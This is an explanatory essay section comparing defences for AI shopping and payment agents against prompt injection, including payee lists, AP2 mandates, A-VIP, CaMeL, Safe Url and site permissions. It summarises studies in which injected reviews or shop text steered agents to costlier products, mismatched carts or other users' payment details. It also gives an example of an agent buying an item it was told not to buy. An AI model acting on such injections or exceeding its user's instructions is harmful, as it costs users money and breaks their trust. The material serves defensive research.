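Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, tested a check of this kind on attacks from a public contest with a prize pool of $6,500. Contestants wrote 4,371 attacks to try to persuade an agent at a simulated bank to send money. Uchibeke replayed the attacks on 14 models, with and without a check on each transfer. The table covers the three contest levels that allowed payments only to listed recipients. Each level had one to three recipients and a limit of $500 to $2,500, and the stricter levels added other caps.

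| Runs containing | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any attack (all runs) | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| A request to pay | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| A completed payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| A payment to an unlisted recipient | 140 | 0 |

Some runs with the check were missing, but the result held where Uchibeke could compare the same attack on the same model with and without the check. In these 68,970 pairs, there were 105 payments to unlisted recipients without the check and none with it.

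The check refuses any recipient who isn't on the list, so any result other than zero payments to unlisted recipients would have meant a bug. The 140 such payments made without the check are more informative, because they measure how much there was to prevent. Without a check, the models paid an unlisted recipient in about 0.18 per cent of runs, and five of the 14 models never did. The 140 payments came from 24 of the 790 contest sessions, with 67 from a single session, so a few successful contestants account for most of the measured benefit.

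The check refused 187 of the 25,640 transfers that the models proposed while it was in place. In 148 of those, the recipient wasn't on the list. The rest had an invalid amount, exceeded a limit or lacked a required code. The check allowed the other 25,453, although all of them followed messages from people attacking the bank. Nearly all the allowed transfers came from one level, where the agent's instructions authorised documented transfers to the approved recipient, so many may have been proper under the contest's rules. Uchibeke didn't try to determine whether any of them was wanted. The test also had no ordinary customers, so it can't show how often the check would refuse a legitimate payment.

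The contestants talked to the agent directly, so this tested direct injection. That hardly matters for the check, which does not use the conversation, but the 0.18 per cent may be a poor estimate for an agent that reads strangers' reviews. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, though others can recompute the main result from the published data.

The check takes almost no time. Uchibeke gives a median of 53 milliseconds, from an earlier paper. The larger drawback for the kettle buyer is that the agent can't use a fourth shop that sells the same kettle for 25 dollars until the user adds it to the list. None of the three rules covers the delivery address, so an injection that has a 38-dollar kettle sent to a stranger's house would pass all of them. A careful developer would add a rule for addresses.

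### Amounts that nobody knows in advance

Fixed limits suit a user who knows roughly what a purchase should cost, but they are less useful when the agent has to work out the right amount from documents. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built 90 cases in which an attacker tries to corrupt the task the agent is already doing. In one, the agent has to settle a buyer's dispute. The shop's order record supports a refund of 899.99 dollars, but the buyer's evidence is meant to make the agent refund 1,074.99 dollars. Both refunds use the same tool and go to the same buyer, and a limit of 2,000 dollars would allow either.

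The researchers tested several defences on five models. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 17.0 per cent of the time and the agents completed 95.3 per cent of harmless tasks. Progent uses a language model to write rules for each task and can update them as results arrive. With Progent, attacks still succeeded 15.4 per cent of the time, and completion of harmless tasks fell to 74.9 per cent. DRIFT removes suspicious text and can also check each call against a plan. Removing text alone cut attack success to 6.6 per cent, and the agents completed 98.0 per cent of harmless tasks. With the plan check added, attack success was 7.0 per cent and completion fell to 88.9 per cent.

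On the two models examined more closely, the action checks in Progent and DRIFT blocked only 11 of 173 corrupted calls. Like the action guards that failed against revised pop-ups, they had no access to the one fact that made the action wrong. A text filter did considerably better here than either action check, so checks on actions are not always the stronger defence.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues suggest accepting each important value only from a source with the authority to set it. The refund amount would have to come from the order record, whatever the buyer wrote. For the kettle purchase, the delivery address could come only from the user's account and the price only from the shop's checkout. The developer must decide in advance which source may set each value. This is manageable for a payment but harder for a judgment such as which kettle is best.

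### Google's signed mandates

A fixed-rule check runs in the agent's software, so the shop and the bank have to trust that somebody set it up properly. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets them check for themselves by exchanging signed records called mandates. A digital signature is a code that a person or program computes from a record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the record and that it hasn't changed since.

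Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe version 0.2 of the protocol, which Google released in April 2026. When the user is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs the final checkout.
2. The agent prepares a Checkout Mandate, which authorises the purchase, and a Payment Mandate, which authorises the amount. Both contain the same hash, a short fingerprint computed from the shop's signed checkout.
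3. A trusted screen, which no language model controls, displays the details. If the user approves, the system signs both mandates.
4. The company that holds the user's payment details verifies the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The shop compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed, then takes the payment.

If somebody changed the price from 38 to 48 dollars after the user approved it, the hash would no longer match and the payment would fail.

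The protocol also lets the agent make purchases while the user is away, without the user seeing the item before paying for it. The user signs "open" mandates beforehand, with constraints such as a maximum amount and a list of payees, and the agent later signs the final mandates with its own key. The shop and the payment companies have to check that the purchase meets the constraints.

### What a valid signature proves

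A valid signature shows that an authorised key was used to approve a particular kettle at a particular price, but not why the agent chose that kettle. If a false review led the agent to choose a poor 38-dollar model over a good 30-dollar one, the shop's checkout is still accurate, the hashes match and every signature is valid. A user who approved the purchase on the trusted screen may never have seen the cheaper kettle.

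The gap can be even wider with ordinary payment records. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under 30 dollars but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. Each record may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. A US Senate bill from July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents that act for users to keep records of their actions. According to Fortune, it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across all three companies.

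Google states in its security document for AP2 that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and relies on the constraints to limit the damage. But Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, found that Google's sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves the constraints empty, so a developer who starts from that sample has to add them.

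### Attacks on AP2 shopping agents

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) tested an AP2 shopping agent with one request for basketball shoes. An injection made the attacker's product rank first in all 10 trials, while it never ranked first without the attack. In a separate test, a malicious user obtained another customer's data in 2 of 10 trials. The mandates remained valid throughout.

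Louck and colleagues ran a larger study on Google's sample code. They used the inexpensive Gemini models that the samples use by default or are being switched to. In all three of their attacks, the harmful text came from a shop.

| Outcome | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| The agent retrieved another user's payment details | 50 | 90% |
| The signed cart didn't match what the user was shown | 50 | 56% |
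| The agent chose the dearer of two suitable products | 90 | 73.3% |

The first two rates come from the last of three rounds in which the researchers improved the attacks against an undefended agent. In the first round they were 32 and 14 per cent. Success also depended heavily on the agent's model. Attempts to sell the more expensive product succeeded 23.3 to 73.3 per cent of the time on 17 Google models, 41.1 per cent on GPT-5.5 and 1.2 per cent on Claude Opus 5.

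None of this shows that customers have lost money through AP2. Every account in the study was fictional, and Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because they could find no complete public deployment. They catalogued 48 threats to the protocol and rated eight as high risk in at least one type of deployment.

A payment rule doesn't protect anyone if a bug lets a payment bypass it. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) reports 33 flaws across three platforms, 14 of them in AP2. Louck established the AP2 flaws mainly by analysing the reference code. They don't depend on which model the agent uses, so a better model wouldn't fix them.

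### A-VIP's bindings

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection). It compares later steps of a purchase with what the user authorised and what the shop displayed, using a separate control for each of the three outcomes in the table.

A-VIP protects payment details by preventing the agent from naming an account. The agent supplies only the current session number. The payment system identifies the user from the login and returns a token that works once, for one cart and one shop. If an injected prompt tells the agent to request somebody else's card, the request has no field for that person's name.

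To protect the cart, the software saves a snapshot of the products and prices as the shop displayed them. It rejects a signed cart with a product the shop didn't display, a changed price, too large a quantity or a total that doesn't equal the sum of its lines. The payee also has to be the shop that displayed the product. If the shop listed the kettle at 30 dollars but the cart lists it at 38, the software rejects the cart even though the user's limit is 40.

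In the researchers' tests, these two controls blocked altered carts and the theft of payment details without rejecting any legitimate purchases. They need only identity checks and arithmetic, so they run on an ordinary processor without a language model.

The bindings rejected none of the 68 carts in which an attack had led the agent to choose a more expensive product, because each cart contained a real product at its displayed price. A-VIP's remaining control is to ask the user for confirmation when the request has no budget and the cart costs more than the cheapest suitable product. All 68 carts met that condition, but so did all 16 legitimate requests in which the user wanted the more expensive product and hadn't stated a budget.

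Another eight legitimate requests did state a budget, and none triggered a question. Louck and colleagues conclude that stating a budget removes the inconvenience without reducing the protection. That seems too optimistic for the kettle agent. Its user asked for a kettle under 40 dollars, so the rule as they describe it would let the agent buy a poor 38-dollar model without asking. The rule also has no effect when the bad product is the cheapest one.

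AP2's own constraints already stop some of the damage when someone fills them in. The researchers applied them to the results of successful attacks on 27 models. A list of allowed payees rejected all 634 redirected payments, and a limit set at the displayed price rejected all 534 inflated ones. The limit accepted all 597 carts with an unrequested extra item, because the total hadn't changed. It rejected all 567 higher-priced products, but only when it was tight, so a user who sets a generous budget to leave the agent some choice loses this protection.

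### CaMeL and plans that text can't change

Rules and signatures apply after the agent has chosen an action. Another approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models.

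For the kettle, the planning model receives only the user's request and a list of tools. The model writes a short program before the agent opens any pages. The program's steps are to search the shops, get each kettle's price and rating, discard any over 40 dollars, and pay for the highest-rated one left. An ordinary program called an interpreter runs these steps. When a step needs information from a page, the interpreter sends the page to a reading model, which returns a value such as "38 dollars" but can't call tools or change the plan. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from, so a policy can block a payment whose payee came from a review.

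An injected review therefore can't add a transfer to the program, but it can still corrupt a value the program uses. If false reviews raise a poor kettle's rating, the program will follow its original steps and buy that kettle. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated a related problem in a version of CaMeL for agents that operate a computer screen. False information on a page could make the agent take a branch of its own plan that suited the attacker, such as one that led to the attacker's website. Their version left out CaMeL's policies on data, which are hard to write for clicks on a screen, and the attacks also got past the extra checks they tried.

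The protection reduces the number of tasks agents complete, although estimates of the loss vary widely. Louck and colleagues put the original loss at several percentage points. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. That test used an adapted version of CaMeL's code, which may explain part of the loss. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also reports a substantial loss when each agent in a group runs CaMeL separately.

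The largest loss in task completion appears in the 90 cases that Zhang, Bertran and colleagues built, where CaMeL cut attack success to 1.3 per cent but the agents completed only 13.3 per cent of harmless tasks. The researchers wrote the policies themselves and required values such as amounts and recipients to come from trusted fields, so different policies might have allowed more tasks. Some of the low attack rate probably comes from the agents finishing so few tasks, which gave them fewer chances to make a bad payment.

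An initial plan works best when the planner can foresee the steps of the task. Li, Wen and colleagues give the example of paying a bill from a named file, where the plan is just to read the file and send the money. A shopping task is less predictable. If a shop unexpectedly requires a login or a code from the user's email, the program stops unless the planner included a branch for it. They found that CaMeL and other designs that depend on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness on AgentDyn, the benchmark where every task includes such a surprise.

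A planner can prepare for more surprises by writing longer programs. In the screen-operating version, an average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo. This version completed 31 of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had managed without isolation, and 62 when the researchers allowed five plans per task and counted any success. Choosing the best of five attempts is reasonable for formatting a document, but an agent can't safely make five purchases to find out which plan works.

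### Link checks in ChatGPT

OpenAI uses a narrower check, called Safe Url, to stop data leaks. A web address can carry data as well as a destination, so an agent that loads an attacker's link may reveal part of the user's conversation without making a payment or submitting a form. OpenAI applies the check to searches and page visits in several products.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the method. A separate program, with no access to anyone's conversations, crawls the public web and records the addresses it finds. Before the agent loads a link automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the record. If the address is there, the page loads, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain this user's secrets. If it isn't, the software tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

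OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites and decided it wasn't enough. A trusted site can redirect the agent elsewhere, and a strict list would cause so many false alarms that users might learn to click through them. Checking exact addresses avoids some of those alarms but causes others. According to an OpenAI help page, if a site has opted out of being catalogued, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to it. A search for kettles in stock near the user's postcode may also produce an address that nobody has published. The user then has to spend a little time approving the link, or the agent has to go to another shop.

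Safe Url doesn't check whether a page's content is true. OpenAI states that Safe Url doesn't guarantee trustworthy content or prevent misleading instructions. A public page full of false kettle reviews would load normally.

### Confirmations, site permissions and blocked categories

ChatGPT's agent pauses before it completes a purchase, so the user can catch a 400-dollar kettle or an unfamiliar address. The pause makes the agent less autonomous, because it can't finish until the user returns. If the kettle is on sale for only an hour while the user is asleep, the agent misses the sale. People also approve many actions they should refuse, as Anthropic's and Yan's experiments showed.

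A confirmation screen helps only with errors the user can see on it. A screen showing a kettle, a price of 38 dollars and a familiar shop gives the user no reason to object. Showing the 30-dollar alternative as well would help more, and A-VIP's comparison with the cheapest suitable product could supply it. But each purchase would then take the user longer, and people use agents partly to avoid comparing products themselves.

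Site permissions limit where the agent can go. They matter most for agents that work inside the user's browser. ChatGPT Atlas does this with the same context and data as the user, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). When Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome in August 2025, it let users grant or withdraw access site by site and blocked whole categories of sites, including financial services.

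If the kettle agent has permission for only three shops, it can't open a fraudster's site, whatever instructions a review contains. Granting permissions takes the user time, and the agent can't read independent reviews or buy from cheaper shops outside those three. Permission for a shop also covers everything strangers have written there, so the agent can still read an injected review on an approved shop's page.

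A category block needs no decisions from the user and works even if the agent has fallen for an injection. Blocking financial sites would stop the agent from logging in to the user's bank and making a transfer. But it wouldn't stop a purchase with a card saved at a shop, and it would prevent useful work such as checking whether a refund had arrived. Companies have had reason to accept that loss, because some attacks still succeed. Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 1.4 per cent when it tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent with improved safeguards, and wrote that a rate of about 1 per cent "still represents meaningful risk".

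### The kettle purchase under each check

The table covers the case where an injection has already got past the text filter and influenced the agent. The user has approved three shops, a 40-dollar limit and a 60-dollar daily cap.

| Bad outcome | Checks that would stop it | Checks that would let it through |
|---|---|---|
| A 400-dollar kettle from an approved shop | Amount limit; probably a confirmation | Payee list, site permissions, Safe Url |
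| 38 dollars paid to an unknown seller | Payee list; A-VIP if that seller didn't display the kettle | Amount limit, daily cap |
| A second 38-dollar kettle on the same day | Daily cap; probably a confirmation | Payee list, limit per purchase |
| A kettle displayed at 30 dollars but charged at 38 | A-VIP's cart binding | Payee list, amount limit, a valid AP2 signature |
| The user's address leaked through a link | Safe Url, unless the user approves the link | Payee list, amount limit, daily cap |
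| A 38-dollar kettle sent to a stranger | A rule for delivery addresses; perhaps a confirmation | Payee list, amount limit, daily cap |
| A poor 38-dollar kettle from an approved shop | None reliably | All of them |

Combining the checks covers most of the cases in the table. A payee list, an amount limit and a daily cap are probably the easiest combination to run, since they need no language model and rarely interrupt the user.

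The poor-quality kettle passes these checks because every fact they can verify is correct. To prevent the purchase, the agent has to judge the reviews well, or the user has to be willing to compare the alternatives. The payment rules can only limit the loss. With a 40-dollar limit, the user loses at most the price of one kettle and may be able to return it.
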